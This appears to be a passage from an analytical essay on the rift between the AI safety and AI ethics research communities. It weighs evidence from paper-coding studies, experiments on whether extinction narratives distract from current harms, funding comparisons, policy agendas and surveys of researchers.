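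On a mixed view, the two sides disagree for real reasons, but a person's community determines which of those reasons she hears. Roytburg and Miller found that over 80 percent of research collaborations stay inside one community, so most people learn about AI from colleagues on their own side. This can divide people who reason equally well. Suppose there are six independent arguments about loss of control, three of which double the odds of catastrophe and three of which halve them. Two students both start at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, and anyone who heard all six would stay there. One student hears all three worrying arguments and one reassuring one, so her odds rise to 4 to 9, or about 31 percent. The other hears one worrying argument and all three reassuring ones, so his odds fall to 1 to 36, or just under 3 percent. Both students weighed the arguments they heard correctly, but they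 should have considered which ones their friends were leaving out.

People can also hear only part of the other side's case. Häggström complains that when Gebru and Torres quoted Hinton's sentence ranking AI takeover above bias, they cut the last 14 words, in which he said that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently".

The Forecasting Research Institute's project counts against the mixed view. Its participants spent weeks on the other group's arguments, but their estimates moved little. According to an extract on the blog Ethical Psychology, the journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that lack of exposure to opposing views can't be the cause, since so much exposure should have moved people more. A defender of the mixed view could reply that a few weeks can't undo years of one-sided reading, or that communities also teach people how much weight an argument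 deserves. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh similarly ask whether some of the tension comes from the disciplines each field draws on. But if communities decide both which arguments people hear and how much weight those arguments get, the mixed view is hard to tell apart from the identity account.

### Predictions of the disagreement account

If beliefs drive the quarrel, hostility should be worst over decisions where those beliefs lead to opposite choices, such as whether to release model weights. It should be mild over subjects like interpretability, which both sides want to study for their own reasons. A researcher who becomes convinced that loss of control is likely should start to favour a halt to AI development even if none of her colleagues do. Factual disagreements should narrow as evidence about advanced systems accumulates, while moral ones persist. People with mixed views should side with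 AI safety on some questions and AI ethics on others, without discomfort.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's coding of papers that engage with the other field fits poorly with this account. Of 1,254 instances of a paper addressing a particular risk or safeguard, 71 percent endorsed it, 26 percent accepted it with conditions and only 1.4 percent contested it. If the two communities deeply disagreed about individual dangers, objections should be more common. The figures fit better with a disagreement about priorities, because a researcher can accept that a risk is real and still think that another should come first. Objections may also be rare because researchers are more polite in papers than elsewhere.

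The real-disagreement account would be weaker if people changed their view of a policy after learning who had proposed it, or if researchers kept their positions despite strong evidence against them. The mixed view also predicts that researchers who move from one community to the other will usually change jobs or friends before they change their minds, and that the arguments they heard as students will influence them more than the ones they hear later.

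## Whether there are two camps, and how often they clash

Boundary work, competition, group identity and honest disagreement are all explanations of a conflict between two groups. There is less to explain if most researchers don't fit into either group, or if the groups rarely fight.

### Whether the communities were ever one

In July 2023 Emily Bender, who co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, published a post titled "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical". She objected that AI safety and AI ethics had never been a single group that could split.

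The history mostly supports her, since fair machine learning and AI safety had separate origins. The closest they came to a shared base was the machine-learning conference ICML, where both held workshops. Some scholars still write as if one field had split. Roytburg and Miller, for instance, say alignment research "has diverged" along two tracks.

Bender was also judging the merits of the two sides. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, cite her post for the view that AI safety's concerns are rooted in eugenics and contain nothing of value. To someone who believes this, the word "schism" gives AI safety undeserved standing as half of a field. Rejecting the word is therefore boundary work, but it also fairly corrects the history.

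If Bender is right about the history, the quarrel is closer to Abbott's account, in which professions with separate origins meet over a problem that neither controls yet. It is less like a family feud, such as the one Collins describes between two schools of sociologists. Social identity theorists can accept either history, since people can compare their group with a similar one without having belonged to both.

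### More positions than two

Bristow and colleagues think the usual descriptions of "AI ethics" and "AI safety" are stereotypes, and they advise readers who are short of time to skip straight to the section that debunks them. They also object to the labels. Calling one side "ethics" is misleading because longtermism is itself a position in moral philosophy. Using "safety" to refer only to extinction implies that a biased police system doesn't threaten the safety of the people it singles out. "Alignment" can be a euphemism, as when a biased system keeps an applicant from getting a job and someone calls it merely "misaligned".

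Bristow and colleagues list nine questions on which people who work on AI disagree, such as whether intelligence can be quantified, whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, and whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic. If each question had only two possible answers, there would be 512 possible sets of opinions, and the two stereotypes would account for two of them. They also name groups that fit neither side, including security professionals, open-source developers, investors, and supporters of effective accelerationism ("e/acc"), who want AI to advance faster. The divide doesn't match the one between left and right either, since some people on each side take uncontrollable AI seriously and others don't.

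The nine questions allow many positions, but that doesn't show how many people hold each one. The answers could be so closely correlated that most researchers still fall near one stereotype or the other. Bristow and colleagues don't know of any attempt to map all the opinions, so they reproduce four maps that other people have drawn, some on social media. They also accept that the two sides really do differ over how likely people are to lose control of AI, so the binary simplifies a real disagreement.

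Other writers divide the field differently, usually in ways that suit their own positions. According to a KQED podcast, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna write in their book *The AI Con* about "boosters", who think AI will bring utopia, and "doomers", who think it will bring collapse or extinction. Both groups expect AI to be enormously powerful, so an ethics researcher who doubts this belongs to neither. Häggström counts accelerationism as a third pole and thinks nobody can fully understand the tension between ethics and safety without considering it. The survey behind *Studying People to Study AI* sorted researchers into four areas to avoid leaving out people who fit neither camp.

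Roytburg and Miller found that researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly publish within their own community, so the two communities exist at least as groups of colleagues, even if opinions don't divide into two kinds. That is enough for the competition and identity accounts, which require only groups that people recognise and belong to. The disagreement account also requires opinions to divide along the same lines as those groups.

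Bristow and colleagues worry that people will start to believe the stereotype and behave accordingly. Political scientists call it "ideological sorting" when opinions on separate questions fall into two opposed bundles, and they regard it as a risk factor for destructive conflict. Sorting makes opponents easier to stereotype and leaves fewer "surprising validators", people who speak up for the other side when they agree with it. Bristow and colleagues think that the press and social media overstate the conflict over AI. Yet they withheld several references, partly to protect individuals, and thanked their reviewers without naming them because the topic was so sensitive, which suggests that some people do find the conflict bitter.

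### How to count a clash

Most descriptions of the quarrel, including the one by Bristow and colleagues, draw on letters, newspapers, blogs and social media, where outspoken people are easy to find. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied research papers instead. The latest version of their study, dated October 2026, covers 3,555 papers, about half from AI safety and half from AI ethics.

Their ethics papers come mainly from the field's two conferences, FAccT and AIES (the conference on AI, ethics and society). AI safety had no comparable conference, so they extended an existing collection with papers from 35 laboratories and research groups, and from individual authors identified in an earlier survey. The groups include small non-profits devoted to extinction risk, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as well as OpenAI, Google Research, Meta and the defence think tank RAND.

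A large language model then read each paper and gave it two scores from 1 to 4. The first, engagement, is for how directly the paper deals with the other field's positions, whether to attack or support them. The second, integration, is for how far it brings the two fields' concerns into one framework. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose an even number of points so that the model could not fall back on a middle value when it was unsure. They treated scores of 1 and 2 as low and 3 and 4 as high, which gives four modes:

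- **Radical confrontation** (high engagement, low integration): the paper rejects the other field's way of seeing the problem.
- **Critical bridging** (high on both): the paper takes on the other field's positions and joins its concerns to its own.
- **Compartmentalized coexistence** (low engagement, high integration): the paper sets the other field's concerns beside its own without discussing its arguments.
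- **Disengagement** (low on both): the paper leaves the other field alone.

A paper did not score highly just for sharing a subject with the other field. An ethics paper about training chatbots on human feedback, which safety researchers also study, scored 1 for engagement unless it discussed the safety field's positions. A polemic against the other field could score 4 for engagement and 1 for integration. A paper that adopted the other field's concerns but dismissed its approach to them could get the same scores, because the instructions treated that as low integration.

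### What the papers do

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had full texts for all but 19 papers. Of the rest, 95.4 percent were disengaged, and the other three modes together came to 163 papers. The counts by field follow from their totals and percentages:

| Mode | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalized coexistence | 24 (1.36%) | 48 (2.71%) | 72 |
| Critical bridging | 21 (1.19%) | 38 (2.14%) | 59 |
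| Radical confrontation | 26 (1.48%) | 6 (0.34%) | 32 |

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, a gap too large to attribute to chance. Safety papers were about twice as likely to coexist with the other field or build bridges to it, though the evidence for the difference in bridging is weaker. Confrontation was the most common of the three modes in ethics papers and the least common in safety papers.

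Seventy-five percent of ethics papers and 60 percent of safety papers did not mention the other field at all. Safety researchers therefore cite ethics research more often than the reverse, though usually only in a sentence or two. Among the papers that did mention the other field, 5.5 percent of the ethics papers confronted it, compared with 0.9 percent of the safety papers.

These figures agree with Häggström's impression that most calls for the other side to step back come from AI ethics. Häggström is on the safety side and was describing public complaints, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted papers and argue for bridging the two fields, so the agreement is some evidence that his impression is right. But some of the gap between 26 papers and 6 may come from differences in what the two fields publish. FAccT and AIES accept essays that criticize a whole way of thinking about technology,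 while an engineering conference would probably reject a paper written mainly to criticize AI ethics. A safety researcher who wanted to write one would post it on a forum such as LessWrong, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not include forum posts.

Confrontational papers draw more of their topics from the other field than disengaged papers do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh listed the risks and remedies that each field studies. In confrontational ethics papers, 30 percent of the topics came from the safety list, compared with 17 percent in disengaged ones. In safety papers, the shares from the ethics list were 57 and 28 percent.

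Confrontational and bridging papers cover much the same topics. About 44 percent of the papers in each group discuss how to describe or prioritise catastrophic risk, compared with 21 percent of coexisting papers. Around a third of each group deals with moral reasoning in AI systems, compared with a tenth of disengaged papers. Bridging papers typically apply a safety technique to an ethical question, such as whose values a system should follow, while confrontational papers express doubt that anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target for the system.

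The two fields rarely clash or cooperate on technical problems. About a fifth of disengaged papers dealt with making systems robust against attack, but none of the 59 bridging papers and none of the 32 confrontational ones did. This fits the disagreement account, which predicts no conflict on subjects where the two sides' beliefs don't lead to opposite choices. But we would see the same pattern if people who work on robustness had no reason to think about the other field.

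### How far to trust the count

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the language model's scores by reading all 172 papers that it had first put in one of the three rarer modes, along with 100 picked at random from the disengaged ones. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. For example, if two judges each sort the same 100 papers into two equal piles, they would agree on about 50 by chance, so a kappa of 0.48 would mean they agreed on 74.

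Their first kappas with the model were modest, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where they disagreed with the model, they read its reasons and changed their own scores if they found the reasons convincing. The kappas then rose to 0.68 and 0.62, and the number of papers in the rarer modes settled at 163. People often correct honest mistakes this way, but reading a fluent argument for a score also makes it harder to reject. The later kappas show that the model's scores were defensible, but the earlier ones better indicate how far someone who had not seen its reasons would have agreed with it.

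They also checked a far larger share of the rare kinds of paper than of the common ones. The model put nearly 3,400 papers in the disengaged group, and people read only 100 of them. If 1% of that group really belonged in the confrontational group, the confrontational group would gain about 34 papers and more than double in size. A random sample of 100 would miss all of the misplaced papers more than a third of the time. No plausible error of this kind would change the main result, since disengagement would still account for more than nine papers in ten, but such an error could easily change which of the rarer modes is the most common.

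The choice of papers probably makes clashes look rarer than they are among people who think about the dangers of AI. Laboratories such as Google Research and Meta do a lot of ordinary machine learning. One of the safety papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite is about how well machine translation improves with scale, so nobody would expect it to discuss AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left out work that describes itself as sociotechnical AI safety, the approach that Lazar and Nelson called for in *Science*, because it was unclear to them how it differs from other safety work. The omitted work probably includes attempts to connect the two camps, and perhaps some confrontation too.

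The cut-off between low and high scores also matters. A paper with one scornful sentence about the other field in its introduction scores 2 for engagement, so it counts as disengaged however rude the sentence is. The 21 percent of ethics papers and 34 percent of safety papers that mention the other field but count as disengaged could include many such remarks, or none.

"Disengagement" may also be too strong a word for what the model measured. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use it for a deliberate refusal to deal with the other field, but a paper gets the same scores if its writer has never thought about that field. Most papers on heart disease don't discuss cancer research, but that doesn't show that cardiologists are avoiding oncology. There is also no comparable count for other pairs of neighbouring fields, such as economics and sociology, so we can't tell whether 95.4 percent is high.

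Two groups can study the same problem for years without arguing about it if neither reads the other's work, so a lack of debate between AI safety and AI ethics doesn't mean that their subjects are moving apart. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the wording of papers year by year and found the two fields growing more alike, mainly because safety papers came to resemble ethics papers. They warn that some of this may come from researchers using the same AI tools to write. But ethics papers now also deal with jailbreaking (tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules), which was once a safety topic.

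### A loud quarrel among few people

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that counting published papers may miss what happens on social media and on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Their count also leaves out open letters and newspaper articles, and so the events that made the quarrel famous in 2023. One of their two examples of an ethics paper confronting AI safety, Gebru and Torres's paper on TESCREAL, appeared in the online journal *First Monday* and is itself outside their sample.

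The quarrel was still going on in such places in 2026. In May the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reported that Bender had told the BBC that AI companies' warnings about their own products draw attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. That month a speaker on the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 complained that Senator Bernie Sanders had mentioned data centres and labour but then concentrated on "doomerism". A guest with contacts in Washington had been asking around about who or what had changed his mind. Both criticisms were about who gets the attention of the public or politicians, which few conference papers can influence.

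Mutual neglect describes the research literature much better than rivalry does, though some of the neglect simply reflects specialization. Papers from the two communities seldom address each other. Fewer than one in a hundred confronts the other side, and four-fifths of those confrontations come from one community. Mutual neglect doesn't describe 2023, however, when well-known people on both sides signed rival statements and criticized each other in the press.

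The evidence best fits a loud quarrel among a few people, while most of their colleagues work on other things. Nobody has directly counted the people involved, and a count of papers can't measure what researchers say in private. Some who wrote the 95 percent of papers that show no hostility may share every grievance on their side and see no reason to mention it in a paper about benchmarks. But if private hostility were widespread, one would expect more than 26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers to show it, particularly at conferences that welcome criticism.

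A quarrel among a few people can still have large effects, because journalists, ministers and students choosing a field hear mostly from the people who seek them out. The students may conclude that they have to pick a side. Boundary work and competition for standing explain this kind of quarrel well, because both concern what people do in front of an outside audience. They need to explain the behaviour of only perhaps a few dozen prominent people, who have the most standing to win or lose. The identity account can explain why thousands of researchers read and cite their own side, but not, on its own, why a few of them write open letters.

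## Whether attention to AI safety costs AI ethics attention or money

The few people who argue in public argue mostly about whether talk of existential risk distracts from the harms AI does today, and researchers have started to measure this. The distraction argument, the first of three objections that Swoboda and colleagues wrote out formally, holds that such talk has several effects, such as more hype and investment in AI, that keep people from dealing with current harms. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it kept anyone from addressing current harms. Investment in AI did rise, for example, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it attracted investors and the faster development then made more people worry about extinction. They accept that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation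 could distract from current harms.

Critics of AI safety use "distraction" to mean several things. Readers might worry less about bias, newspapers might cover it less, foundations might fund less work on it, or ministers might leave it off an agenda. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, the public may still care about bias but have no say in who speaks at a summit.

### What readers worry about

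In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments with 10,800 people, 9,300 of them American. They registered their hypotheses before collecting data, so they couldn't choose them to fit the results. Some participants read five headlines about existential risk, each with a short introduction. Others read five about immediate harms or five about the benefits of AI, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ only in content.

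The headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February 2024 and by 0.25 in June. If extinction distracts readers, the same headlines should have lowered their ratings of immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. These are the changes Hoes and Gilardi found instead:

| What people rated about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
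|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | February 2024 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability of causing them | June 2024 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability of causing them | June 2024 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | May 2024 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | June 2024 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Size of the impact | May 2024 | 1–10 | –0.42 | 0.051 |
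| Size of the impact | June 2024 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so three or four would have passed that threshold by luck even if none were true. They adjusted the p-values upwards to account for this.

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is clearly more than chance. The only decrease was in perceived impact in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in June. The June experiment was larger, and its participants rated every statement, whereas those in May rated one of each kind. But half of the May participants were British and none of the June participants were, so Hoes and Gilardi haven't ruled out a drop among British readers.

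Zhu found that people treat only a few issues as important at once, but the rating scale in these experiments lets participants rate every harm as important. A participant can give both extinction and bias an eight out of ten and still campaign about only one of them. In the earlier experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank outcomes and sign a petition, which are closer to real choices, but their published test of distraction relies on the ratings. Each participant also read only five headlines, while the public saw months of them in 2023.

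A much smaller experiment from 2023, which Häggström cites, had similar results. Friedrich surveyed 82 students as a project for a course on AI safety, asking some about safety first and others about bias first. Students who worried more about one tended to worry more about the other, with a correlation of 0.28, though the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.47. Thinking about safety first did not reduce students' concern about bias or their support for policies against it or for funding research on it, and thinking about bias first did not reduce concern about safety. The only significant effect was that students asked about safety first were more supportive of policies against bias, but with six such comparisons, the chance of at least one false positive is roughly one in four. A survey this small could also easily miss a modest loss of concern.

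Warnings about extinction may draw little public concern away from AI ethics. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk have not mobilised people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They found that concern about AI rises when people hear about harm to jobs, relationships and mental health. AI ethics is best known for its work on discrimination, so stories about unemployment may take more attention from a campaign against biased policing than stories about extinction do.

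On this evidence, neither community was drawing readers' concern away from the other, at least in the short run. Researchers could study the longer run by asking the same people several times over a year to divide a fixed budget among different harms.

### What people searched for and read

In late 2023, Erich Grunewald compared several real-world indicators from before and after that spring, when the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement put existential risk in the news. He considered each indicator weak by itself. Grunewald works in AI governance and places himself closer to the safety side.

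One measure was Google searches for 14 topics: four subjects such as algorithmic bias, five researchers including Bender and Gebru, and five organisations including the AI Now Institute. Searches for 11 of the 14 were higher after the spring than between ChatGPT's release and the spring. Searches for "AI ethics" rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), and searches for copyright rose by 1.3. Searches for autonomous weapons, Bender and the Alan Turing Institute fell.

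These increases can't show that AI safety did no harm, because ChatGPT was making people curious about everything about AI. Grunewald therefore estimated the effect of searches for existential risk on searches for each topic after controlling for general interest in AI, which he assumed drives both. For ten topics, he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. When searches for existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for Bender rose by 0.4 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group against biased AI, rose by 0.3, while searches for copyright fell by 0.3.

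Grunewald found that attention to existential risk had not reduced interest in current harms, with copyright as the one possible exception. But his estimated effect on searches for "AI ethics" was also negative, at –0.1, with a plausible range from –0.24 to –0.02. Searches for both terms had risen a great deal, but if his model is right, they would have risen slightly more without the talk of extinction.

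The model may well be wrong, because it assumes that general interest in AI is the only thing that affects both kinds of search, and Grunewald admits that other causes probably exist. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 about a week before the pause letter, and people who tried it may then have searched for both its dangers and its use of copyrighted books. Searches for Bender may have risen because reporters asked her to respond to the letter. If so, talk of extinction brought her attention, but as a critic of AI safety rather than as an expert on language models.

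He also counted Twitter followers. Bender, the AI Now co-founder Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who criticises exaggerated claims about AI, all gained followers suddenly during or soon after the spring. But people may follow critics to watch an argument without reading anything they write about bias.

None of these indicators measures press coverage. Searches and follower counts reflect what audiences looked for, and an editor could have dropped an investigation into a hiring system to run a story about Hinton without changing either. To find out whether the press gave bias less space, someone would need to count articles on each subject week by week, compare the counts with AI coverage overall, and check whether stories about extinction were followed by fewer or more stories about bias. Zhu did this for the Gulf War and the budget deficit. Without a similar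 study of AI, the best evidence is that ethics topics gained attention in 2023, though perhaps slightly less than they otherwise would have.

### What funders paid for

Money is easier to count than attention, though the totals depend heavily on what belongs to each field. The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025 and gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its September 2026 post, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, gives its totals for three years. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 12 more funders, with estimates based partly on public information and partly on guesses.

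AI ethics has no equivalent list that covers all its funders. Its biggest recent commitment is $500 million from Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that includes Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar (MacArthur Foundation, *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*). The first grants from the coalition's shared fund total more than $18 million (Mellon Foundation, *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, 2026).

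| Source of money | Period | Amount | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 2024 | $168 million | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $351 million | The same |
| Coefficient Giving | 2026, expected | Over $1 billion | The same |
| 12 other safety funders listed by Manifund | 2025 | About $157 million | Grants for AI safety, with some money counted twice |
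| 12 other safety funders listed by Manifund | 2026, expected | About $850 million | The same |
| UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, from Manifund | Total as of November 2026 | Over £27 million | Alignment research, paid for jointly with companies and donors |
| Ten American foundations | Pledged November 2023, no end date | Over $200 million | Current harms of AI |
| Humanity AI, from MacArthur Foundation | Five years, pledged 2025 | $500 million | AI in relation to the arts, labour, democracy, education and security |
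| Humanity AI's shared fund, from Mellon Foundation | May 2026 | Over $18 million | $8 million in grants and $10 million set aside for an open call |

The British row covers only one programme, not the institute's whole budget. Governments also fund safety research in other ways. In the United States, for example, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, a programme that offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for work on interpretability, control and robustness.

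Coefficient Giving's total for 2025 depends on which grants are counted. Its fund for "navigating transformative AI" lists $324 million in grants. Manifund puts the total at $409 million by adding a second fund for global catastrophic risks, which is not limited to AI. Coefficient Giving's own figure is $351 million. Depending on which figure is used, the safety funders in the table gave between $480 million and $570 million that year.

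These figures also define "safety" broadly. Coefficient Giving's grants include $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which measures how fast AI is improving and doesn't try to make it safer. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorts the 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported in 2025 and puts 86 percent of the money under AI, which would reduce the fund's $35 million to about $30 million. In 2026 the same fund gave $8 million through a "Fairness Track", a name that fits AI ethics better than AI safety. The largest uncertainty is the OpenAI Foundation, which accounts for $250 million of the expected total for 2026. It had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by November, and one of its four priorities in that area is the effect of AI on young people.

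The ethics total could also shrink. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* reports that the first round gave $500,000 to the Pulitzer Center to help journalists report on AI, and the same amount to the group Student Defense for guidance to colleges on adopting it. Another $3 million went to a project led by Data & Society on giving communities a say in how people build and use AI, which is much closer to what AI ethics researchers do. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* describes some of the coalition's members as supporters of the humanities and others as opponents of inequality. If half of the $500 million went to work that AI ethics researchers would recognise as their own, that would be $50 million a year instead of $100 million.

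Under any of these definitions, large donors give far more to AI safety than to AI ethics. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment organisation, is more than Humanity AI would spend in a year and a half at an even pace. If Humanity AI's whole pledge is counted as AI ethics, its $100 million a year would be about 16 percent of the two fields' combined money at the 2025 level of safety funding, and about 5 percent at the level expected for 2026. The table does not count what universities spend on their many AI ethics researchers or what AI companies spend on their many safety researchers.

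A share can fall without AI safety having taken the money, as the earlier calculation with invented figures showed. Donors' accounts suggest that AI safety's money mostly came from elsewhere. Coefficient Giving's alternatives to AI safety are causes such as global health and farm animal welfare, and it says it is increasing its giving to both in 2026. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that its total giving grew by more than half in 2025, and that the amount it directed from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation more than doubled. AI ethics groups were never likely to receive much of this money.

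The foundations that pay for AI ethics did not withdraw their funding either. Grunewald found that the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 for five years in 2021 and $1.33 million for three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's grants to Gebru's institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. Foundations take months to decide on grants, so Ford may have chosen the 2023 ones before the open letters. But the ten foundations pledged their $200 million in November 2023, after the letters, and Humanity AI followed in 2025.

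Philanthropic money was therefore largely uncontested. It is harder to say this of money inside companies and governments. When a company cuts its ethics team while investing in safety, as some reportedly did in 2023, an executive may have moved posts from one team to the other, or may have cut the ethics team to save money and hired safety researchers for unrelated reasons. Yearly staffing figures for each team would help to distinguish the two. For governments, researchers would need the grant applications that public research agencies funded and rejected, coded by subject under both a broad and a narrow definition of safety. It would be crowding out if AI ethics proposals began to fail more often when a safety programme opened within the same budget.

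### Which subjects reach an agenda

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human, treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction among individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas leave documented social and environmental harms less visible.

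The clearest example of scarcity is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023. Grunewald counted four roundtables on risks. Three dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one combined democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. He took this as some evidence that existential risk had crowded out other subjects. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. Grunewald thought this reasonable and compared it to an environmental summit choosing climate change over litter because only climate change needs every country to act. The comparison works less well for bias, since companies sell the same models all over the world.

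The result was different in US policymaking, where the agenda had no fixed length. In October 2023 Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, warned that putting hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts resources and "legislative attention". At the end of that month President Biden issued an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the dangers of advanced systems, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights, privacy and election interference. Officials can easily add a section to an order, whereas the organisers of a two-day summit have to leave something out.

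Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, thinks that AI companies respond to evidence of harm by drawing attention to future dangers, whereas tobacco companies responded by asking for more research. He notes that a US government document from 2016 and a European Commission document from 2021 listed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. But in September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the extinction statement, and moments later praised the voluntary rules that companies had drawn up in the United States. Within months, he says, she was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

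Kayser-Bril's examples show that extinction joined the agenda, but not that it displaced discrimination. Corporate lobbying over costs could have led von der Leyen to weaken the Act even if no one had mentioned extinction. Friedrich suggests that the open letters may have helped the law, because a group of members of the European Parliament wrote their own version of the pause letter, although they doubted the original's claims about existential risk, and this may have sped up the Act. Friedrich and Kayser-Bril both infer causes from the order of events.

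Britain's decision in 2025 to drop bias from its AI institute's remit is the clearest case of an AI ethics subject losing an official place, but it doesn't fully fit the distraction argument, because ministers also dropped the word "safety" from the institute's name. Blaming AI safety would require evidence that ministers kept catastrophic risks in the remit at the expense of bias, and that they would not have dropped bias anyway.

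The two communities therefore competed for places on agendas, at least where the number of places was fixed in advance. Researchers could use public records to find out how often AI ethics lost a place because of AI safety. Many parliaments publish the names of witnesses at committee hearings, and some governments publish lists of ministers' meetings. Researchers could count how many places each community received before and after March 2023 on committees that kept the same number of seats. They would also need to check who lost the places that safety researchers gained, since those might have belonged to company lobbyists or experts on unrelated subjects.

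## Whether beliefs or group membership decide which side researchers take

Rivalry over budgets and places at summits may explain how the two communities treat each other, but not why a particular researcher belongs to one rather than the other. Someone who already fears that humans will lose control of AI will probably look for colleagues who share the fear, and those colleagues will then give her more reasons for it. Sociologists call the first process selection and the second influence. Both produce a community whose members agree, so it's impossible to tell from the agreement alone which process caused it.

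A single survey of researchers' beliefs, taken after they have joined AI safety or AI ethics, cannot show whether they chose their group because of those beliefs or adopted the beliefs after joining. Suppose 100 students start work on AI, and 50 of them think people may well lose control of it. If they choose by belief, 40 of those 50 might join AI safety and 10 AI ethics, while 40 of the doubters join ethics and 10 join safety. Believers then make up 80% of the safety group and 20% of the ethics group. If the students instead join whichever group offers them a supervisor, each group might start with 25 believers and 25 doubters. The percentages would end up the same if 15 doubters in the safety group came to believe in the danger and 15 believers in the ethics group stopped believing in it.

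Political scientists have this difficulty with parties, since voters may adopt their party's opinions or choose a party that already shares theirs. *The Policy Basis of Group Sentiments* cites evidence for both, and finds that people's liking for a social group also depends on whether it shares their views on policy. One way to separate the two explanations is to question the same people twice. Nemčok, Wass and Vesa did this around two welfare reforms in Finland in *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, and found that voters moved towards the measures their preferred parties had started. A similar study of AI would interview doctoral students in their first months, before they had met either community, and again two years later.

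### What surveys of researchers recorded

The survey that comes closest to recording both belief and community is a small one. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at the NeurIPS conference, and received 111 replies. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Respondents gave their occupation and rated nine statements from 1, for strong disagreement, to 5, for strong agreement. These are the average ratings for five of them:

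| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

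In Field's survey, safety researchers differed sharply from the other respondents on how serious the danger is and on whether people could switch off a dangerous system. They differed much less on whether advanced systems will try to preserve themselves, although that is one of the main reasons they give for being worried. If their reasons had led them to worry, one might expect a larger gap there. But the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from only seven people. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey, so they may have known one another. The survey had no category for AI ethics, and an ethics researcher at a university would have counted as an academic.

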